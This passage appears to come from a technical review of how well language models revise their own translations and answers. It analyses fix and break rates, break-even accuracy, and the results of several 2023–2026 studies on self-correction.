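In its main experiment, *Ladders in Chaos* tested Qwen3-32B, the smaller Qwen3-4B and GPT-4o-mini. Each model translated 960 segments from English into Chinese, German, Russian, Dutch, Romanian and Arabic, and was then asked repeatedly, with the same request, for a better version until it had produced 30 translations. The table gives COMET-22 scores, followed by reference-based MetricX scores, for which lower is better.

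| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.33 / 3.98 | 82.11 / 3.40 | 82.13 / 3.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.42 / 5.69 | 78.71 / 5.04 | 78.87 / 4.85 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.22 / 3.56 | 82.86 / 3.13 | 82.93 / 3.00 |

For the two larger models, nearly all of the COMET gain comes in the second round. MetricX keeps improving in the third round, by about a quarter to a third as much as in the second. After about five rounds the scores level off, and in some languages they fall. For Qwen3-32B's German translations, COMET has already fallen by the third round, from 81.59 to 81.49.

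These experiments sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which lets the model pick less likely words fairly often. Some first translations therefore contain errors that a lower temperature would have avoided, and part of the improvement in the second round may come from repairing them. Wu, Troshin and colleagues did get better results at lower temperatures when they ran revision without any selection afterwards. But repairing these errors can't explain all of the improvement, because Tan and colleagues set the temperature to zero and still found gains for most models.

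### What human readers preferred

Wu, Troshin and colleagues also asked native speakers, all unpaid volunteers from universities, to compare Qwen3-32B's translations without knowing which was which. The volunteers judged accuracy, fluency and style separately on 100 segments per comparison in Dutch, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, and on fewer in German.

In two of the three comparisons, CometKiwi picked the best of 30 translations, so those two do not test self-refinement alone. The 30 came either from successive rounds of revision or from independent attempts at the same prompt. The cells below add up the raw counts for all five languages, leaving out ties and unclear cases.

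| Comparison | Accuracy | Fluency | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 against round 2 | 95 to 100 | 42 to 88 | 40 to 77 |
| Round 1 against the best of 30 rounds | 72 to 129 | 28 to 126 | 76 to 102 |
| Best of 30 independent attempts against the best of 30 rounds | 119 to 88 | 22 to 60 | 74 to 98 |

The paper reports clear improvements in accuracy, fluency and style after one extra round. The counts support this for fluency and style, where the second translation wins about twice as often as the first, but not for accuracy, where the split is nearly even. The second translation leads on accuracy only because of Arabic, where it wins 30 to 15. In the other four languages combined, the first translation wins 80 to 70.

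Revision looks a little better when the differences are separated by severity. When readers saw a major or critical difference in accuracy, they favoured the second translation by 55 to 39. Among minor differences, they favoured the first by 56 to 45. A plain retry may fix some serious errors while adding small ones, but the samples are small enough that this pattern could be due to chance.

The result is similar after 30 rounds. When CometKiwi selects from both pools, the revised translations lose to the independent ones on accuracy by 119 to 88. The whole deficit comes from minor differences (79 to 44), while major and critical ones split almost evenly (40 to 44). The smoother text seems to come with small departures from the source. These are perhaps acceptable in exchange for better style in a novel or an advertisement, but they are more serious in a contract or a set of dosage instructions.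 Wu, Troshin and colleagues warn that readers struggle to spot errors in a fluent translation.

Preferences also varied a lot by language. Dutch readers disliked the style of the best-of-30 revisions and preferred the first translation by 42 to 12, while Chinese readers preferred the revisions by 43 to 9. An average over five languages hides this difference, so anyone planning to use repeated revision for one language would do better to check a sample with native speakers.

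### How much history to keep

Wu, Troshin and colleagues suspect that accuracy declines because the source has less influence as translations accumulate in the conversation. After 30 rounds with the full history, the model's context contains one copy of the source and 29 versions of its own text. They therefore tried showing the model only the source, its first translation and its latest one.

This table compares the resulting pools of 30, with CometKiwi again choosing the winner. As before, each cell gives COMET-22 and then MetricX.

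| Model | 30 rounds, full history | 30 rounds, first and latest only | 30 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 83.28 / 2.69 | 83.72 / 2.56 | 83.47 / 3.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.86 / 4.07 | 81.42 / 3.84 | 81.46 / 4.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.96 / 2.51 | 84.23 / 2.50 | 83.81 / 2.86 |

Trimming the history raises COMET scores for all three models by 0.27 to 0.56 points. MetricX improves for the Qwen models and hardly changes for GPT-4o-mini. Independent attempts beat revision on COMET for both Qwen models when the history is full, but have no meaningful lead anywhere when it is trimmed.

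Repetition is a likely reason. A second translation is almost never identical to the first, so early rounds give the scorer much more variety than the same number of independent attempts. In late rounds, a model that sees the full history starts copying its earlier translations word for word. It copies less when it sees fewer of them.

Someone who simply keeps asking won't get these scores, because without CometKiwi to choose a translation, they are left after 30 rounds with the last one, which is about as good as the third and sometimes worse. Trimming helps here too, since it made Qwen3-32B's COMET scores decline less over the later rounds. It also cut the computing time for a 30-round run in one language from 14 hours to a little over four. Human readers never compared the trimmed version with the full one, so nobody has confirmed that trimming restores accuracy.

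The choice of which earlier translations to show the model matters less in ordinary use, where two or three rounds are enough. At round 3 the model has produced only two translations, so the full history is the same as the first and latest.

### Thinking before translating

If a complete draft is what helps, a reasoning model might be able to write and revise one in its chain of thought. In practice these models seem to do little of this when they translate. Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, compared four of them with thinking switched on and off, translating from English into nine languages. The scores are averages on XCOMET:

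| Model | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 80.1 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| Command A Reasoning | 77.3 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.9 | 78.7 |

Thinking made the score worse in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and language. The exception was Claude's Persian.

The chains of thought suggest why. The models mostly split the text into pieces and translated each piece once. Rajaee and colleagues counted the words "Wait" and "Alternatively" as signs of a change of mind, and found an average of 1.56 per text for Command A Reasoning and no more than 0.11 for the other three models. Counting two English words is a crude measure, but the result matches what they found by reading the chains.

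Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation*, got a similar result with six Qwen3 models of different sizes and ten languages. Thinking before translating usually changed scores by less than half a MetricX point, and the models tended to do slightly better without it. The researchers then trained a small Google model to think before translating from English into Xhosa. Training it on explanations of how to translate each sentence worked no better than ordinary training. Training it on chains of thought from multi-step translation prompts beat ordinary training by up to 3.5 BLEU points, and most of that gain came from the attempted translations in those chains.

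Rajaee and colleagues trained Command A Reasoning on examples that contained a draft followed by revisions for accuracy and fluency. The average score rose from 77.3 to 82.0. Training the model on the same final translations without any reasoning raised the score to 81.5, so the drafting and revising added only half a point. They had also been selective about the examples. Another Cohere model had produced four successive versions of some 320,000 documents, and fewer than 10% of these improved by even half a MetricX point between the first version and the last, which suggests that a strong translator often has little left to fix.

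Thinking does seem to help when sentences depend on each other. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis tested 12 models on pairs of English sentences where the French translation of a pronoun or repeated word in one sentence depends on the other. The best models benefited from reasoning. General test sets contain few such cases, so an average over hundreds of ordinary segments could easily fail to show this benefit.

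### Thinking before revising

In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025) measured what happens when the model thinks during the revision instead. They tested 12 reasoning models on texts ranging from literature to biomedical abstracts, and controlled the thinking budget, which is the maximum number of tokens a model may write before it has to answer.

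In tests of direct translation, a larger thinking budget did little. COMET for Qwen3-14B went from 0.805 with no thinking to 0.799 with a budget of 1,000 tokens. Inserting the word "wait" to make a model continue when it would have stopped lowered 55 of 64 scores. Models that other researchers had trained specifically to reason about metaphors were an exception. On text containing metaphors, they improved up to a budget of about 500 tokens, then stopped using the extra allowance.

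To test revision, Li and colleagues gave each Qwen3 model its own first translation, written without thinking, and asked for a refined version. They conclude that thinking is highly effective for revision, especially for mid-sized models. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced the scores below by comparing each translation with a human reference and rating it from 0 to 100. The last column comes from their experiment on inserting "wait" and shows direct translation with the same thinking budget but no forced continuation.

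| Model | First translation, no thinking | Revision, no thinking | Revision, 1,000 tokens | Direct translation, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 69.3 | 69.8 | 69.4 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.3 | 80.9 | 82.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.3 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.2 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 92.6 |

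Thinking improved the revisions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-1.7B's revisions scored 1.4 points below its original translations without thinking and 0.6 points above them with it. Qwen3-4B went from no gain to a gain of 1.2 points. The largest model improved slightly either way, and the smallest showed no clear pattern.

But the scores in the last column undermine the contrast with direct translation, because a model that thought for up to 1,000 tokens and translated once did about as well as one that translated, thought and revised. Revision does somewhat better in the ratings that Gemini gave without a reference, but most of the gain there also appears with direct translation. Li and colleagues report COMET only for direct translation, so the apparent difference between the two uses of thinking may be due in large part to the choice of score. Their data support only the narrower claim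 that a small model should think before revising.

Having a model critique its own translation before revising it can make the translation worse. Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, had seven models of 7 to 27 billion parameters translate sentences from the British and German parliaments. A second pass without feedback improved the translations slightly. When the models instead scored and criticised their own translations and then used that feedback to revise them, the average XCOMET score fell from 83.46 to 81.40.

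## Questions with a right answer: corrections against new errors

When a question has one right answer, revision can correct a wrong answer or make a right one wrong. Whether it raises accuracy depends on what share of wrong answers it corrects, what share of right answers it makes wrong, and how many answers were right to begin with.

### When one revision pays

Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right. The fix rate *c* is the share of wrong first answers that revision corrects, and the break rate *b* is the share of right first answers that it spoils. Accuracy after one revision is

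$$p' = p(1-b) + (1-p)c$$

The first term counts right answers that survive, and the second counts wrong answers that the model fixes. Accuracy goes up only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pb*, which means that

$$\frac{c}{b} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If half of a model's first answers are right, revision improves its accuracy whenever the share of wrong answers it corrects is larger than the share of right answers it makes wrong. If 90% of the first answers are right, the first share has to be more than nine times the second, and at 98% it has to be more than 49 times.

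Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, then revises every answer. If it fixes 10% of the wrong answers and spoils 2% of the right ones, it gains 10 answers and loses 18. Its score falls to 892, even though it fixes wrong answers at five times the rate it spoils right ones.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports a real case like this. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ test set. When it revised its answers, it fixed 122 of its 349 wrong ones, or 35%, and broke 159 of its 2,921 right ones, or 5.4%. The fix rate was 6.4 times the break rate, but at a starting accuracy of 89%, it needed to be 8.4 times the break rate to keep accuracy from falling.

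Solving the inequality for *p* gives a break-even accuracy. Revision pays only if

$$p < \frac{c}{b+c}$$

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived the same formula for accuracy after revision and measured both rates for 11 models. To prompt a revision, they just asked the question again. The table gives their results for seven models on GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems, along with the break-even accuracy calculated from the two rates. All figures are percentages.

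| Model | First answer | After revision | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.2 | 60.9 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 58 |
| GLM4-9B | 64.9 | 63.7 | 19.0 | 12.1 | 61 |
| Llama3-8B | 71.0 | 78.1 | 44.9 | 8.3 | 84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 | 84.0 | 33.8 | 4.4 | 88 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.7 | 92.7 | 48.1 | 2.7 | 95 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 92.1 | 23.9 | 3.2 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7 | 95.9 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 99 |

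GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 2.7 points and GPT-4 Turbo lost 1.5, largely because GPT-4 Turbo started with higher accuracy, not because the older model is much better at revising. Their break-even accuracies are both about 88%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo started below that level while GPT-4 Turbo started above it. GPT-4 Turbo would have gained about 1.9 points if it had started at GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy and kept its own fix and break rates.

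Across all 11 models and three test sets, accuracy rose in 24 of the 33 combinations, fell in seven and stayed the same in two. GPT-4 Turbo was the only model to lose accuracy on all three. Most of the gains were under three points.

A strong model may also be at a disadvantage because its remaining errors are the hard ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy fixed only 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model fixed 27% and 29%. At that accuracy and fix rate, a model does worse overall if it changes more than about 1.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. The paper calls the inverse relationship between accuracy and fix rate a paradox, but the relationship isn't general. In the table above, Llama3-70B has the highest fix rate and DeepSeek-7B, the least accurate model, has the lowest.

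Follow-up prompts that fix more wrong answers usually also break more right ones. When Yang and colleagues urged Llama3-8B to criticise its answer instead of simply asking it again, the share of wrong answers it fixed on GSM8K rose from 44.9% to 47.9%, but the share of right answers it broke rose from 8.3% to 22.3%. At the model's starting accuracy of 71%, that would turn a seven-point gain in accuracy into a two-point loss.

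### Repeated revision

If both rates stay the same from one revision to the next, the formula also gives the result of revising many times. Let *p*₀ be the accuracy of the first answers and *pₙ* the accuracy after *n* revisions. Then

$$p_{n+1} = c + (1-b-c)\,p_n$$

Accuracy stops changing when *pₙ*₊₁ equals *pₙ*, which happens at *c*/(*b* + *c*). This is the break-even accuracy again. Subtracting it from both sides shows that each revision multiplies the remaining distance by the same factor:

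$$p_n = \frac{c}{b+c} + (1-b-c)^n\left(p_0 - \frac{c}{b+c}\right)$$

Starting accuracy affects how many revisions it takes to approach the limit, but not the limit itself. For Llama3-8B on GSM8K the factor is 0.47, so each revision covers a little more than half the remaining distance. The formula predicts 81.5% after two revisions, 83.0% after three and 84.4% in the long run. If its rates stayed the same for every revision, GPT-4 Turbo would fall from 93.6% towards 88%. If an answer key prevents revisions from breaking any correct answers, *b* is zero and the limit is 100% for any model that fixes some of its wrong answers.

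Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested this on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the two rates from a single revision, used them to predict the whole accuracy curve, and report that it closely matched the results of five actual revisions. They also set the starting accuracy artificially high or low, and accuracy converged to the same value each time.

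They call the limit an upper bound, but this is true only for models that start below it. The formula suits their setup because the model saw only its latest answer at each step. In an ordinary chat, the model would see all its earlier answers, and the rates could change as the conversation grew.

Constant rates are a strong assumption even in their setup, because some errors are easier to fix than others. Suppose half of a model's errors are slips that each revision has a 60% chance of fixing, and the other half are on problems the model can't solve. The first revision fixes 30% of the errors, but the second fixes only 17% of those left, because most of them are now on problems the model can't solve. A forecast based on the first revision would be too optimistic. Yang and colleagues found the rates stable enough in their data, but they acknowledge that the real process can be much more complicated.

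Others have since arrived at the same two rates. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses them to study any step that takes an answer and returns another, and examines whether rates measured on some tasks predict the results on others. It also cites independent work by Liu and Meng (2026), who treat repeated revision as a chain with two states, right and wrong.

### The 2023 results

The best-known evidence against self-refinement comes from Huang and colleagues. Besides their experiments with oracle labels, they ran the same loop without the labels. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and used the review to answer again, so one revision took three calls and two took five. GPT-3.5 answered the full test sets, and the other models answered samples of 200 questions. One of the test sets, CommonSenseQA, consists of everyday multiple-choice questions with five options.

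| Model | GSM8K: first answer, one revision, two revisions | CommonSenseQA: first answer, one revision, two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9, 75.1, 74.7 | 75.8, 38.1, 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5, 91.5, 89.0 | 82.0, 79.5, 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5, 88.0, 90.0 | 84.0, 81.5, 83.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0, 43.5, 36.5 | 64.0, 37.5, 36.5 |

On the first two question sets, every revised score is lower than the initial one. On the third, HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, GPT-4 scored 49% at first, 49% after one revision and 43% after two, but that test had only 100 questions.

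Accuracy fell most for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, by so much that the model must have spoiled half of its right answers even if it fixed none of its errors. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this set often look somewhat relevant, so a request to review the answer pushes the model towards another one. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and its changes spoiled more right answers than they fixed wrong ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models' inability to judge their own reasoning.

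Three review prompts were tested on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and none raised either model's score on GSM8K or CommonSenseQA above that of its first answers. The mildest prompt was "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." With it, GPT-4-Turbo's GSM8K score fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. A prompt that asked the model to find the problems if its answer was wrong lowered GPT-4-Turbo's CommonSenseQA score from 84.0% to 74.5% after one revision. With the mildest prompt, Llama-2 lost only four points on GSM8K after the first revision, but its CommonSenseQA score fell from 64% to 24%.

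Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that biased prompts and random sampling had caused much of the damage. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 correctly answers that a snake in tall grass is likely to be in a field. When prompted to find problems with this answer, it responds that snakes also live in forests and switches to "tropical forest". It keeps "field" when prompted instead to verify whether the answer is the most appropriate one.

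With neutral wording and a temperature of zero, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA no longer collapsed. In four variants of the procedure, it went from 75.92% to 76.00%, 75.92% to 76.49%, 75.35% to 74.77%, and 75.35% to 75.92%. On 1,221 questions, these are net changes of +1, +7, −7 and +7 questions. This is good evidence that the setup caused the collapse. The results only very weakly support the claim in the paper's title, because net changes this small, in both directions, don't show that the method corrects answers.

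### Five newer models

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues reported much better results. They expected revision to work on only some kinds of task, so they chose ones where it might plausibly help.

The clearest case is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, a puzzle in which the solver must set each variable to true or false so that every condition holds. A condition might be "x1 is true or x15 is false". One puzzle in the paper has 19 variables and 40 conditions. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one takes 40 short steps, one per condition.

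BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) is a collection of 23 difficult tasks, mostly reasoning, which the researchers split into open and multiple-choice questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert-level academic questions, and they used the multiple-choice ones without images. They also used the games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to three target words.

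The model answered and then revised on SAT and the games. On BBEH and HLE, it also wrote a separate critique before revising. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant gain. Scores are percentages except in Wordle and Codenames, which have their own point systems.

| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
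| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0* | 75.6 → 93.6* | 78.6 → 92.7* | 60.7 → 82.9* | 97.0 → 100* |
| BBEH, open | 17.0 → 25.7* | 28.8 → 31.9* | 35.3 → 47.0* | 38.2 → 43.4* | 80.9 → 82.3* |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8* | 42.0 → 47.8* | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| HLE, multiple choice | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0* | 16.5 → 23.5* | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Wordle | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.37* | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.28* | 0.42 → 0.44 |
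| Hangman | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7* | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Codenames | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29* | 1.89 → 2.07* |

Scores rose in 31 of the 35 combinations, 19 of them significantly. The last column includes results from two models. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through the study, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE, Wordle and Hangman.

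DeepSeek V3.1 solved 184 of the 234 SAT puzzles at the first attempt. Revision fixed 34 of the 50 wrong answers (14.5% of all puzzles) and spoiled one correct answer (0.4%). The fix rate was therefore 68% of wrong answers, and the break rate was 0.5% of correct ones. At this starting accuracy, revision breaks even when the fix rate is about 3.7 times the break rate, and DeepSeek's fix rate was more than 100 times its break rate.

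When Claude Haiku 4.5 revised its 400 answers on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, it corrected 51 (12.75%) and made 53 right answers wrong (13.25%), so its score changed only from 35.0% to 34.5%. It corrected 20% of its wrong answers but spoiled 38% of its right ones. The net loss was small only because it had few right answers to lose. At 75.8%, GPT-3.5's initial accuracy on CommonSenseQA, the same two rates would have lowered the score by 24 points.

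Stav and colleagues report fixes and breaks as shares of all questions. When most first answers are wrong, this understates how often revision breaks a right answer. The next table converts their figures to fix and break rates, in that order.

| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 50%, 6% | 74%, 0% | 68%, 0.5% | 58%, 0.7% | 100%, 0% |
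| BBEH, open | 15%, 24% | 14%, 24% | 22%, 7% | 24%, 25% | 9%, 0.5% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 12%, 35% | 20%, 38% | 11%, 8% | 27%, 23% | 25%, 3% |
| HLE, multiple choice | 10%, 63% | 12%, 77% | 17%, 63% | 19%, 52% | 16%, 27% |

On SAT, the models correct many wrong answers and leave the right ones alone. On HLE, nearly the opposite happens. Claude Haiku changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones and still gained 2.5 points, because it had 178 wrong answers it could correct. Its second answer was right 23% of the time when the first had been right and 12% when the first had been wrong, so it depended only weakly on the first. Random guessing among the five options would score 20%, more than any of the four smaller models scored on the first attempt. Their gains on HLE therefore look more like the result of guessing again than of correcting errors.

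The game results give an idea of how noisy the scores are. Mistral Large never changed a Wordle guess on revision, yet its score fell from 0.018 to 0.003, so the two runs must have differed for some other reason. At the other extreme, Claude Haiku replaced 98.7% of its Codenames clues, and its score dropped.

### Which subtasks gained

To find out what makes revision useful, Stav and colleagues looked at the 23 BBEH subtasks separately. They had two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate each subtask from 1 to 100 on how easy an answer is to check and how much reasoning the subtask takes. They then compared the ratings with the average gain from revision across the five models.

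Higher ratings for checkability and reasoning both went with larger gains. The rank correlation with the gain (1 means the orderings match perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated) was 0.65 for checkability and 0.54 for reasoning. Starting accuracy had almost no correlation with the gain (0.05), so it doesn't explain the pattern.

| Subtask | Reasoning | Checkability | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
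| Zebra puzzles (logic grids) | 97 | 36 | +16.2 |
| Web of lies (who is telling the truth) | 89 | 62 | +13.4 |
| Object counting | 34 | 70 | +10.1 |
| Dyck languages (matching brackets) | 66 | 83 | +3.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 90 | 32 | −2.1 |
| Sarcasm detection | 22 | 18 | −3.4 |
| Movie recommendation | 12 | 8 | −4.3 |

The results at the extremes make sense, because a model can recheck a logic grid and find a contradiction but has nothing to check a film recommendation against. Between the extremes, the ratings predict the results poorly. Bracket matching is the most checkable subtask but gained only three points, and the score fell on the geometry task, which needs a lot of reasoning.

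Averaging over the models also makes the relationship look stronger than it is for any single model. Checkability correlated significantly with the gain for three of the five models, and reasoning did for two. The ratings are also opinions about the tasks. The two judges agreed closely, but nobody measured whether the five models could actually check the answers.

The prompts are a bigger problem. On BBEH, the first prompt instructs the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine" or its multiple-choice equivalent, with no invitation to reason. The revision prompt includes the line "You may think step by step". A model that reasons properly only at the second attempt should gain most on the subtasks that need the most reasoning, which is the correlation the paper reports. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompts added no information about the task, but allowing the model to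 reason can matter just as much. On HLE, where the first prompt already included an instruction to reason step by step, three of the five models showed no significant gain.

The SAT prompts differ in a similar way. The first prompt asks for an assignment that satisfies the formula, and the revision prompt tells the model to check every clause in turn. Including that instruction in the first prompt might have produced some of the gain without revision.

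All the experiments used a temperature of zero, and none compared revision with a baseline that used the same number of model calls. They therefore can't show whether revision works better than using the extra calls for new attempts.

### Why the later results look better

Starting accuracy explains part of the contrast with the 2023 results. GPT-4 got 95.5% of its GSM8K questions right at first, so it needed a fix rate 21 times its break rate to break even. On the open BBEH questions, the four weaker models started between 17% and 38%. At that level, revision can raise accuracy even when the break rate is higher than the fix rate, as happened with Mistral Large, Claude Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

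The kind of task also matters. Huang and colleagues tested no task like SAT, where a model can confirm that an answer is right by following a simple procedure. Some of their follow-up prompts also told the model to look for problems, while the later prompts explicitly allow it to keep its answer.

On multiple-choice questions, the two papers' results are closer than their main claims suggest. When they can't easily check their answers, most of the newer models still change a large share of their right answers to wrong ones. So the 2026 paper mostly adds a class of tasks on which revision works, and doesn't refute the 2023 paper's results on multiple-choice questions.

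### Gains from unreadable answers

Researchers still disagree about how much of the newer gains comes from better answers. A grading program has to find the final answer in the model's text and normally marks the answer wrong if it can't. When a revision puts the same correct answer in a form the program can read, the score goes up even though the model hasn't corrected anything.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated these cases from real changes of answer. Qwen3.5-9B gained 14.5 points from revision on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. Of these, 13.8 came from questions where the first answer was unreadable, and only 0.7 from questions where both answers were readable. Most of their other tests on models with 4 to 12 billion parameters gave a similar result. One exception was TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, where the 4-billion-parameter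 model made a real gain of three points.

The two smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, did change many readable answers, mostly for the worse. Running out of space before reaching an answer can also produce false losses. The 2-billion-parameter model lost 21 points on GSM8K with prompts that often caused this, but fewer than two with repaired prompts.

An unreadable first answer may also have been wrong, so Chen, Qu and Wang took the text the models had already written and forced them to end it with a valid option or number. This reduced the 9-billion-parameter model's gain on MMLU from 14.5 points to 5.3, which supports their explanation for most of the gain but leaves the rest unexplained. Some of the first answers broke off before the model had finished reasoning. A second attempt may really help in those cases, though a higher length limit would probably help as much.

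They ran the same comparison on two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Revision raised the models' scores by 8 to 27.5 points, but in all five tests, none of the net gain came from answers that were readable the first time. Between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable, so these tests provide little evidence of how the models revise under normal conditions. Stav and colleagues don't report how many of their first answers were unreadable, so it is unclear how much of their gain would remain if those answers were excluded.

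Zhang's larger survey, from September 2026, has a related weakness. It covers 29 open models and 82 combinations of model and test. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of these combinations: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gain on GSM8K, from 17.4% to 43.0%, but 17.4% is implausibly low for a model of that kind. Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.7% at its first attempt in the same survey, compared with 91.9% in the 2024 tests by Yang and colleagues. A gap that large suggests a problem with the prompts, length limits or grading, so large gains from such low starting scores are not good evidence that the models corrected their errors.

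Zhang also tested revising only the answers that look doubtful, as a way around the break-even condition. A small program, trained on questions with known answers, decides from the first response whether to ask for a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, the same approach blocked every useful revision by Qwen3-Coder-30B and missed a gain of almost 28 points. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records don't show that the training and test questions were always separate.

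None of these studies includes the strongest commercial models of late 2026. Such models would get most of these questions right at the first attempt, so even a low rate of new errors could outweigh the corrections. A model that starts at 98% accuracy and fixes a quarter of its errors ends up less accurate if it also changes more than about one in 200 of its right answers to wrong ones.

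## Why models miss their own errors, and what reasoning training changes

To correct a wrong answer deliberately, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the mistake and produce a better answer. A low fix rate could come from a failure at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which one. A model that can't detect its errors needs an outside check, but the check won't help much if the model can't repair the errors that the check finds.

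A model can also fix an answer without identifying the error, because a request to revise often makes it solve the problem again, and the new attempt may be right. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Claude 3 Haiku labelled only 15 of its 148 wrong maths solutions as incorrect, yet it corrected 43 when asked to check its work. GPT-3.5 labelled 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as incorrect but corrected a slightly smaller share of them. The labelling test used only wrong solutions, so a model that labelled everything incorrect would have got a perfect score.

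### Which step fails

Early evidence suggested that models have trouble locating errors. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. They asked five models to identify the first faulty step in each solution, or to report that there was none. GPT-4 did best and was right 53% of the time. Human annotators without special expertise agreed with one another almost perfectly.

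They then gave PaLM 2 the true location of each mistake. A program cut the solution off just before the faulty step and had the model write a different step, then finish the solution. This fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the program cut at a random place. Knowing the location helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong on every task, so the second half of the paper's title, "but can correct them given the error location", somewhat overstates the result.

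In later studies, models also failed to fix most of the errors that were flagged for them. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model told only that its answer was wrong corrected 16.9% of its errors, and hints about where to look raised this to 19–20%. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) applied a small classifier to a model's internal activations, which flagged 178 real arithmetic errors with only 22 false alarms. When the researchers prompted the model to redo the flagged steps, it fixed at most 11.8% of the errors.

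In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested all three abilities in eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Each model wrote its solution one step at a time and then judged whether the answer was right. If it judged the answer wrong, it named the first faulty step and restarted from the step before it.

The models were poor judges of their own answers. They flagged 68% of the wrong answers, but also 33% of the right ones. The whole loop fixed 6.2% of wrong answers and broke 10.9% of right ones. At those rates, it raises accuracy only if fewer than about 36% of first answers are right. Collecting nine verdicts instead of one didn't solve this. When all nine had to agree that an answer was wrong, the models broke fewer right answers but also fixed fewer wrong ones.

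Locating the error worked better, provided the solution had clear steps. When solutions were written one step at a time, the models restarted from a point before the first error 60–80% of the time, compared with 30–45% for an ordinary chain of thought. A restart from an error-free beginning was two to four times as likely to reach the right answer. These figures are approximate because three other models judged the "true" location of the error, and all three agreed only about half the time.

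Samanta and colleagues also found that when a model judged its answer wrong but couldn't find a faulty step, its first answer was usually right. About half of those right first answers ended up wrong. Going back to the first answer in such cases, and whenever the model ran out of attempts, turned the overall loss into a small gain.

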